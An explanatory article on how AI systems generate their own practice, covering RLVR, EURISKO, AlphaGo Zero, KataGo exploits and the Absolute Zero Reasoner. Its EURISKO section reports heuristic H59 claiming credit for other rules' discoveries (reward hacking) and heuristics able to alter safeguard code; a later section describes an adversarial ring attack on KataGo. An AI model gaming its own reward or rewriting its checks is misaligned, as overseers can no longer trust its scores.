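# How AI systems teach themselves new abilities, and how to tell whether it worked

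## What it means for an AI system to teach itself

An AI system teaches itself when it makes some of its own practice material, learns from that material and keeps the result for later use. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that design better machines. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some of these models now set their own programming problems, write instructions for their own later use, or produce the data used to update them.

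The terms for AI self-teaching are loose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-distill, self-evolve and self-verify, and argues that such labels hide great differences in ambition and risk. Systems are easier to compare if the work is split into five steps: finding a gap in what the system can do, generating practice for that gap, practising, storing the result, and testing whether the system gained anything. Few systems do all five unaided. People often choose the gap or write the test, so it helps to ask who carried out each step. *Recursively Self-Improving Electromagnetic Spectrum Agents* (2026) uses a similar split: diagnosing capability gaps, generating candidate changes, validating them, and passing the accepted ones on to the next round. That scheme has no separate practice step because the agent rewrites its components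 directly.

### Weights, base models and harnesses

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. Developers set these numbers in pretraining, when they run the network over a vast body of text and code and adjust the weights a little at a time to make the predictions more accurate. The base model is the pretrained model before self-directed learning begins.

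On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The harness is the code around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which it acts. For example, a harness can run a program the model has just written and put any error message into the next prompt. The same model can therefore do well in one harness and badly in another.

### One example through the five steps

Suppose a programmer wants a model's help with a Python library that books meeting rooms and was released after the model's pretraining ended. In this library, a booking from 9:00 to 10:00 still occupies the room at 10:00, so the next one must start at 10:01, whereas most calendar software lets it start at 10:00. The base model follows the common convention and writes code that books the next meeting at 10:00, so the library reports a clash.

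A knowledge gap is a class of tasks that the system fails but could learn to do. To find one, the system tries a range of small tasks with the library and sorts its failures. Practice won't fix some of them. For example, a task may need an internet connection that the test machine lacks. Back-to-back bookings are a knowledge gap because the model gets most of them wrong and the system can use the library to see the right behaviour.

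The system then writes practice tasks aimed at the gap, such as fitting three meetings into one morning. The model writing the tasks is called the proposer. A solver attempts each task and a verifier judges the attempt, though one model may play all three roles. A good proposer avoids tasks that the solver always gets right or has no hope of solving. It chooses tasks with high learnability, which is the improvement that practice on a task is likely to bring. Most systems estimate learnability from the solver's current success rate.

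Each task also needs a correct answer, which the system can get here by running the library and recording what happens. If it couldn't run the library, it might ask itself the same question ten times and adopt the most common answer. An answer that is treated as correct only because the model produced it or voted for it is called a pseudo-label. In the booking example, the most common answer would probably follow the ordinary calendar convention, and the model would then train on that mistake.

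Practice can change the weights, and the usual method in the recent work is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a task, an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the accepted outputs more likely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, define the quantity to maximise as an expected reward. In slightly simplified notation it is

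J(θ) = E[ r(y, a) ]

where θ stands for the weights, y for the model's answer to a task, a for the correct answer and r for the reward. The average runs over the tasks and over answers that the model itself generates. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, instead trains the model to reproduce a worked solution that someone else supplies. RLVR needs no worked solution, only a way to check the result.

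A common version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares a group of attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a booking task pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the successes. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of the standard method, because the problems that most need new reasoning give no training signal.

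What the system learned has to outlast the session, but it doesn't have to be stored in the weights. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) distinguishes systems that revise their prompts, memories and playbooks from systems that modify their harness (tools, workflows and code). For the booking library, a skill file would be enough. A skill file is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a class of tasks. Here it might contain a single instruction to leave a minute between meetings.

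Files are easy to read and move. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code wrote packages of code and instructions for a simulated robot. The researchers froze three of the packages and gave them to DeepSeek-flash, a cheaper model that had no part in writing them. DeepSeek-flash read only the instruction file and succeeded in 147 of 150 trials. The packages' code succeeded in 148 without any model involved, so the files contained what Claude Code had worked out.

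A change to the weights is harder to inspect than a note, but the model doesn't have to find the right note and load it. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a way to move lessons from notes into weights. Before the system removes a stored experience, it checks the transfer by comparing the updated model without the notes to the base model with them.

The last step is to test the gain with a held-out test and a control arm. A held-out test is a set of tasks that played no part in practice or in the choice between versions. A control arm is a comparison run that is the same except for the ingredient under test. For the booking library, this would be the base model with the same harness and number of attempts, but without the new file or weights. Testing should also cover ordinary calendar libraries. If the model now leaves an unnecessary minute between meetings there, practice has caused a regression,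 the loss of an ability the system had before.

### The meanings of "zero start"

Many self-teaching systems have "Zero" in their names, but the input they start without differs from system to system. A reader therefore learns little from the phrase "zero start" unless the writer also says which input is missing and which are still supplied.

AI systems that teach themselves often do so without human demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues use "zero" for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that starts directly from the base model, with no worked solutions from people or other models. Experts still choose the practice questions and supply the correct answers. In their Absolute Zero Reasoner, experts don't choose the questions either, because the model writes its own programming problems. The system still needs a pretrained model, three kinds of task that the researchers defined,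 and a program that runs the code and checks the answers.

Having no answer labels is different from having no human questions. A system may have thousands of human questions without answers, in which case it must compute the answers or fall back on pseudo-labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats the source of the reward and the source of the practice as two separate axes. A system can depend entirely on people for one while being largely independent of them for the other.

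A system may also lack task feedback, so that it never finds out whether its attempts work. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* tested nearly this situation. In one condition, Claude Code had to write its robot package without ever running it, using only the simulator's source code, the list of available commands and a description of the task. These packages succeeded on 76% to 98% of layouts that the agent had never seen. The researchers kept the better of two drafts each time, which introduced a little feedback. Packages from sessions that allowed practice were not detectably better, though the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more.

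In the strictest sense, an AI system that teaches itself starts with no prior knowledge. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) began with two networks that had random weights. One writes short programs for a simple virtual computer, and the other learns to predict the bytes those programs output. The first network earns more reward when its programs' output would push the predictor further in the direction of the predictor's recent learning. Although neither network trained on natural data, the predictor's error on text, images and speech fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power. The system still had some prior knowledge built in through the researchers' choices. They supplied the programming language, chose the reward formula after trying several at small scale, and tuned the training settings using natural text and DNA data.

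Unlike the random network in that experiment, a pretrained model that trains on "zero data" can already read English, write Python and do arithmetic before it sets its first problem. Cowsik and colleagues had to design a language in which every string of symbols runs, because their network had not learned any syntax, while the Absolute Zero Reasoner could propose working Python from the start. Its results also depended heavily on the base model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from the same procedure. These results don't measure how much of the final ability came from pretraining, but together with the robot packages that worked without a single trial run, they suggest that most of it usually does.

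### A higher score, a steadier ability or a new one

Suppose the model passed 20% of booking tasks before practice and passes 70% afterwards. It may still be no better at using the library. The practice material may have contained test questions, a problem researchers call contamination, or the model may have learned only the answer format the grader expects.

The gain may also be elicitation, which means making an ability that the base model already had show up more often. If the base model wrote correct code on one try in five, practice may only have raised that rate. This is a real benefit to anyone who asks the model once, but the base model would already have succeeded at least once in twenty independent tries about 99% of the time. An ability is new if the trained model succeeds where the base model keeps failing even over a very large number of tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning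 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* makes the same distinction using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Researchers disagree about which of the two RLVR usually produces. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics problems. The trained versions solved more when each model had only a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. This points to elicitation, and perhaps to some loss of variety. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure, because a model can reach a correct final number by faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. When the researchers also required correct reasoning,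 the benefit of training held at every number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. The answer seems to vary with the task and with how strictly researchers grade, so a finding about one system is weak evidence about the next. Testing a new system therefore requires giving its base model many attempts and reading some of the successful ones.

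The robot experiments show that a more consistent ability can be mistaken for a greater one. In each round, Claude Code either repaired its previous package or wrote a new one without the history. Repair won 26 of 34 rounds, by 15 percentage points on average. But the new packages varied widely, solving from 4 to 44 of 45 layouts within one series. When the researchers compared only the best package from each side, repair did better in five series and rewriting in three. Keeping the earlier work produced good packages more reliably, but there was little sign that it improved the best ones.

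### Stronger teachers and recursive self-improvement

If a stronger model writes the booking tasks, solves them and gives the solutions to a weaker model, the weaker model may learn the library well, but it has not taught itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* includes both self-teaching and teaching by another model. Claude Code revised its own packages from round to round, while DeepSeek-flash followed instructions that a stronger model had written. An account of self-teaching should therefore name every other model that wrote, graded or filtered the practice.

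Recursive self-improvement requires more than self-teaching. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A model that learns one library and then another by the same fixed procedure is teaching itself. If it also rewrites its method of finding gaps, and the new method shapes how it learns the next library, the process has become recursive. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's older distinction between weak recursive self-improvement, which works within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, and strong recursive self-improvement, which improves the ability to improve. According to the paper, no known deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

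Some AI companies apply the term to any AI feedback on improving models, while others reserve it for full autonomy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The article also cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. That is a striking degree of automation, but a finished model does not learn from its own practice just by doing research on its successor.

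*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, proposes five levels of self-direction, which The Rundown AI summarises in *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At Level 1 the AI carries out upgrades that people designed, and at Level 2 it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Level 3 it also chooses what to learn next, and at Level 4 it controls how it adapts after release. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself, though people may still set the objectives and veto a release. The researchers sorted 491 papers on this scale and placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at Level 5. The levels measure how much control the AI has over the process, not how much it improves. A Level 5 system can redesign itself at length without getting better, even though a Level 1 procedure can produce a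 large improvement.

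## EURISKO and AlphaGo Zero: earlier programs that made their own practice

Two programs, EURISKO and AlphaGo Zero, made their own practice before the era of large language models. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, set its own tasks and could rewrite the rules that guided it. AlphaGo Zero followed a procedure it could not change. The source of AlphaGo Zero's gains is fairly clear, but it is much harder to say how much of EURISKO's success came from practice and how much from Lenat.

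### AM and its agenda

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. In *AM*, his Stanford doctoral thesis, Lenat (1976) describes giving the program 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was like a form with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them blank at first. AM had no concept of number or proof. It worked only by choosing a slot and trying to fill it, which sometimes produced a new concept with blank slots of its own.

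One heuristic was to loosen conditions that are almost never true. In Lenat's illustration, AM compares 244 random pairs of lists and finds only two pairs that are equal, so it searches for a looser version of equality. By loosening equality between sets, AM arrived at "has the same length as", a first step towards numbers. Another heuristic was to study the inputs that give a function its most extreme outputs. If the function lists a number's divisors, this leads to the primes, which have the fewest divisors.

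AM kept its proposed tasks on an agenda, ranked by priority. Each task came with one or more reasons, and each reason had a rating R. Every concept also had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which Lenat set at the start and AM later adjusted. The types of action and slot had fixed worths. AM calculated a task's priority as

priority = √(ΣR²)/1000 × (0.2 × worth of action + 0.3 × worth of slot + 0.5 × worth of concept)

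with the first factor capped at 1. Suppose the task is to check the examples of primes, and it has four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor is then 0.648. If checking has a worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and primes 800, the second factor is 630 and the priority is 408. AM normally ran the task at the top of the list, and a priority of 408 allowed it about 41 seconds of computing time.

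A typical run of AM took about 200 tasks and an hour of computing, and expanded the initial 115 concepts to about 300. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of effort. AM rediscovered the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. On its own, it found no mathematics that was new to humanity.

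Lenat also tested whether the scores mattered. When he set every concept's starting worth to 200, AM made largely the same discoveries but took about three times as long to make each one. Having AM choose at random among the top 20 tasks slowed it by a similar factor. These early controls suggest that the ranking mainly saved time. They don't show where the discoveries came from, because AM kept the same heuristics and starting concepts throughout.

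### EURISKO and the fleet tournaments

AM could invent mathematical concepts but not new heuristics, and Lenat came to believe this was why it eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a successor that treated each heuristic as a concept with its own slots and worth, so heuristics could modify other heuristics. The new program also had a separate agenda for each topic, which kept it on one subject long enough to get past the obvious ideas.

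EURISKO's best-known test was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Most battles depended on fleet design rather than tactics, so a program could practise by simulating battles. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the weapons, damage and rules, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships.

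EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles between the versions and looked for differences that could explain who won. It turned these differences into design rules, checked them against earlier battles and used the surviving rules to guide the next variations. The worth scores also changed. The score for energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 over many simulations, because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them.

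The final fleet had 96 ships, while most opponents had about 20. Most of the 96 were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. One was so tiny and agile that ordinary ships could not hit it. EURISKO found this design by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of a losing fleet. In a typical tournament battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5, but after five exchanges the enemy had none left.

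EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. The second win is better evidence that the program had learned something reusable. Many of its old designs were now illegal, but its general rule of favouring nearly extreme solutions still led to a key ship in the new fleet.

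EURISKO had learned to exploit this particular game, and Lenat saw little use for this in real naval design. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The practice took 1,300 hours of computing, and Lenat went through the results after every 12 hours or so. He removed heuristics that he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. In his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the importance of some and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

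This estimate is candid, but Lenat did not base it on a measurement. He does not report a run without his own edits, or a simpler search with the same simulator and computing time. The tournaments therefore show that Lenat and EURISKO succeeded together, but they don't show that the self-written heuristics were responsible. His work on simulated evolution came closer to a fair comparison. The organisms hardly improved under random mutation, but they improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations.

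### The heuristic that claimed other rules' discoveries

EURISKO had an internal version of the credit problem because it raised the worth of heuristics that seemed to produce good results. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon had a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see what H59 was doing so well. After close monitoring, he found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

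Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It was hard to prevent in EURISKO because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic that EURISKO had written. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO deleted. The program could also change the loop that selected and ran its tasks, but Lenat reports that its attempts always introduced bugs.

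### The dispute over why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program AM as a case study of AI methodology. They objected that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. They saw the same problem more widely in AI, where researchers built large programs without clearly stating the ideas in them, so others could not reliably build on the work.

Lenat accepted the general lesson and admitted that his thesis was sloppy in places. For example, the code merged some heuristics that the thesis listed separately, so AM actually had about 150 rules, some very large. He maintained that he had described the control structure accurately but the rules in too little detail.

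*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, followed the critique in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. It defended AM partly with a new explanation of the program's success, which stressed how a program represents its ideas. Lenat had described the mechanism in his EURISKO paper. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp. To generalise "a set of sets", it could replace "set" with "list" in the code and get "a list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to the code often produced good mathematics because Lisp was already close to mathematics.

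The same trick failed on heuristics because their code could run to more than a page, and random changes mostly produced useless rules. Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Useful variations then became common again.

If this explanation is right, Lisp's designers deserve some of the credit for AM's discoveries, and Lenat deserves some of the credit for EURISKO's new heuristics because he redesigned the slots. But Lenat explained his results using criteria for the kinds of subject that suit such programs, and he admitted that the argument was circular because he had derived the criteria from those same results.

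Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote in 1987 that AM had shown interesting and novel behaviour but was a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain that behaviour. AM's early promise had also faded by then. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

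Programs have long used self-play to learn games, with successes in draughts, backgammon and chess, but most relied on features or starting weights that people had designed. The first versions of AlphaGo began by imitating human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed that step and started from a neural network with random weights.

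In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the winner is the one who controls more of the board at the end. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and gives two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of who will win. A tree search then uses the network to look ahead. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for exploration:

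U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The total counts the visits to all moves from that position. At first the search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. The bonus for a move shrinks each time the search tries it, so good results matter more as the search goes on.

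After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. Suppose the network gives a quiet move 50% and a sacrifice 10%, but the sacrifice works in the search and 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go to it. In the opening moves of a practice game, π is proportional to the visit counts, so the sacrifice now has a probability of 75%. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network alone because it examines what could happen next.

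The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, then records the result z as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and its prediction closer to the result, by minimising

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the weights and the last term, with its constant k, discourages very large weights. The better network then makes the next search stronger, and that search supplies better moves to learn from.

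The network always has an opponent of equal strength, so the practice doesn't start out hopelessly hard or become too easy. Later language-model systems aim for the same balance by having a proposer set tasks for a solver. Unlike H59, the network cannot improve its score by changing the records, because a fixed program applies the rules and decides who won.

The best version of AlphaGo Zero's network so far generated all the practice games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest version played 400 games against it and had to win more than 55% of them to replace it. A new version of exactly equal strength would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty.

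AlphaGo Zero's zero start means that it had no human games and no hand-made Go strategy. Silver and colleagues list what it did have:

- the complete rules, including the legal moves in each position and the method of scoring a finished game
- an encoding of the board as a 19 × 19 image, with the last eight positions of each side's stones and the colour to play
- the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game

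They also took the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run. After that, training ran without human intervention.

### How strong it became, and why

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Silver and colleagues tracked its progress in Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The rating rose smoothly from random play, without the swings or forgetting that earlier work had suggested. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match.

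A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. The researchers then held a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | No | 3,055 |

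The last row shows how much the program still depended on search after training. Without search, its rating fell by more than 2,000 points, to below AlphaGo Fan's.

The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. To measure the effect of the design, the researchers trained four kinds of network on the same set of self-play games. Using a newer type called a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and combining move choice and position evaluation in one network added around 600 more. These two changes, both made by people, could account for much of the lead over AlphaGo Lee.

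A better comparison used the same network design but trained it on human games. That network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54% right while the self-taught network from the three-day run got 49%. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The networks differed in what they learned to predict as well as in whose games they used, since one copied the single move a person had played and the other learned from the search's probabilities for every move. The experiment therefore compares self-play with search to imitation, and doesn't isolate the effect of removing human games.

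AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started by learning from human games and used hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero won their match by 89 games to 11. Human games were therefore unnecessary for reaching this level. They may even have held Master back, though the hand-made features could also explain its loss.

Credit for the results is much easier to assign for AlphaGo Zero than for EURISKO. Lenat applied his own judgement to EURISKO's process every morning, and nobody can now rerun those months without him. Silver and colleagues wrote down what they supplied, did not intervene in training, and compared versions that shared most of their parts. When a comparison changed two things at once, readers can at least see which two. AlphaGo Zero's narrow task made this possible, because the winner of a Go game is undisputed, while the value of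 a mathematical concept is open to dispute.

### Weaknesses that self-play did not find

An Elo rating depends on which opponents a program has played. Silver and colleagues included results against human champions to avoid what they call self-play bias, which would have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. But even with such results included, a rating mostly reflects play in the kinds of positions that strong players reach against each other.

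A program with such a rating can still have serious weaknesses. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, learned through an improved version of AlphaGo Zero's loop and plays at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well in the ordinary sense.

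The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The method is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

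A likely reason is that self-play only trains a program to avoid mistakes that one of the two sides can exploit. If neither copy ever attacks a ring properly, neither learns to defend one, and millions more games may not help. The promotion test can also miss the weakness, since the old and new versions may share it. It took an opponent with a different goal to expose it.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested that repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the other replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, a design that came from image recognition. Some of the repairs stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were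 variations on the ring, so the defenders had learned to handle particular examples of the danger but not the danger in general.

KataGo's case shows that a program can be far stronger than any human in normal play and still lose to an amateur who knows how to exploit a weakness. AlphaGo Zero's victories were still real, and outsiders could not try the same attack on it because DeepMind never released the program.

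## Absolute Zero Reasoner: self-set programming problems checked by running the code

AlphaGo Zero could practise without human games because a fixed program determined who had won. Programming allows a similar check on a much wider range of tasks, since a computer can run code and show what it returns. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2025, one language model both proposes problems and solves them, and its work is checked by running the code in Python.

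### One training round

To make each task, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. The system then hides the program, the input or the output, and the same model has to recover it from the other two.

The proposer works from examples, so the system first needs a stock of them. Zhao and colleagues supplied one seed program, which returns its input unchanged, though the base model could have started without it. The base model wrote more programs from there until it had a store, or buffer, of tasks of each type. Its weights don't change at this stage. The researchers also tried filling the buffers with human-written problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and final mathematics scores were lower.

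In each round, the proposer sees six past tasks picked at random, and its instructions ask for something different that takes several steps of reasoning to solve. The proposal must then pass three filters:

- The program runs on the input without an error and returns something.
- The program uses no forbidden modules, such as those that read the clock, produce random numbers or start other programs.
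- Two separate runs give the same output.

Every proposal that passes goes into a buffer, whatever reward the proposer later earns for it. If too few pass, the system makes up the shortfall with old tasks from the buffer.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer also gets −1 if its task fails the filters. A single update then adjusts the shared weights using the rewards from both roles. The method scores each attempt against all the others in the same role on the same type of task, which Group Relative Policy Optimization does not do.

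### Three tasks from one program

Suppose the proposer writes this program and the input [1, 2, 3]:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n * n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

The program squares the odd numbers and adds them up, so Python returns 1 + 9 = 10.

In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and must predict the output. It can't run the code, so it has to work through the steps in writing to reach 10.

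In an abduction task, the solver sees the program and the output 10, and must find an input that produces that output. The proposer used [1, 2, 3], but [3, 1] gives the same result, so the system runs the program on the solver's input and checks whether it returns 10.

In an induction task, the solver has to write the program itself. The proposer takes a program from a buffer and writes ten inputs for it, along with a short message to help the solver. Python computes the ten outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, which might include [5] → 25 and [2, 4] → 0. Its program must also give the right outputs for the five hidden inputs, so the solver can't succeed by listing the answers it has seen.

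### The proposer's reward

To estimate a task's learnability, the system has the solver try it eight times and calculates the success rate, s. The proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise r = 1 − s

A task that the solver gets right once in eight tries therefore earns 0.875, and one that it gets right four times earns 0.5. A task earns nothing if the solver succeeds all eight times or fails all eight times.

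As with the booking tasks, the solver learns little from problems it always solves, because there are no mistakes to discourage, or from problems it never solves, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

The formula seems to favour tasks that are almost impossible, because a single success earns the most. But the solver will usually fail such a task all eight times, and then the proposer gets nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p and the tries are independent, the average reward is

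(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The proposer's average reward is highest, at about 0.65, for tasks that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. For tasks that the solver gets right 1% of the time, it is only 0.07.

The formula uses only the success rate before practice, so it measures difficulty, which is just a rough guide to learnability. Suppose a program does a calculation too long for the solver to follow and then returns True or False. The solver would guess correctly about half the time, and the proposer would keep getting a reward of about 0.5, though the solver might never learn anything.

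One published transcript shows how this could happen. A Llama model (Llama is Meta's family of language models) had to predict the output of a short program. In its reasoning, it gave a variable a value that appears nowhere in the code, but its answer, "False", was correct. Measuring improvement directly would require training the solver on a task and then testing it on similar ones, which would take far more computation than eight tries.

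### How much the models improved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. Their main runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights, and a version of it specialised for code. Although the models practised only programming, mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coding model. Coding scores rose by 3.2 and 5.0 points, respectively.

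The table compares these results with three models trained on curated examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is Alibaba's own trained version of the general model, CodeR1-12k was trained on coding problems, and Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on mathematics and science problems. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

| Model | Curated examples | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
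|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after self-set practice | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder after self-set practice | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Over 1 million | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

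The self-taught coding model beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points overall. This lead is narrow, since one more correct answer in a 30-question mathematics contest adds almost 0.3 points to the overall score. Most of the rival models had also practised only coding or only mathematics, and several did better in mathematics, with scores of up to 45.8. The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more striking, because the general model gained as much on these tests from self-set practice as it did from the training on more than a million examples that Alibaba used to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

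Some scores fell, which the averages don't show. On HumanEval+, a test of writing short Python functions, the general 7B model's score fell from 73.2 to 71.3, and a general 14B model's fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

The coding models' overall gains grew with size, from 5.7 points for the smallest to 13.2 for the largest. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works better on more capable models. But the general models' scores imply a much weaker trend, with gains of 7.0 points at 7 billion weights and about 8.0 at 14 billion. The largest coding model also started with a lower mathematics score than the coding model with 7 billion weights, 20.2 against 23.9, so the test before training may have missed some of its ability. Other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve in mathematics even when the rewards are random, which is another reason to suspect that some of these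 gains are elicitation.

Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 in an earlier project that trained it on human-written mathematics problems.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the general 7B model. The model's overall score was 39.8 before training and 46.8 after training with the full method.

| Version | Overall score |
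|---|---|
| Full method | 46.8 |
| Trains the solver but not the proposer | 45.4 |
| Doesn't show the proposer past tasks | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

Training the proposer added only 1.4 points, so an untrained proposer was enough for 80% of the gain. In this system, varied tasks with correct answers seem to have mattered much more than the learnability reward.

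### What running the code can certify

Running a program shows what output it returned for a given input, which is enough to mark deduction and abduction tasks correctly without a person or a vote among the model's own answers. For induction, it shows only that the solver's program works on the inputs tested. The filter for consistent output can also let through a program that gives the same result twice but a different one the third time.

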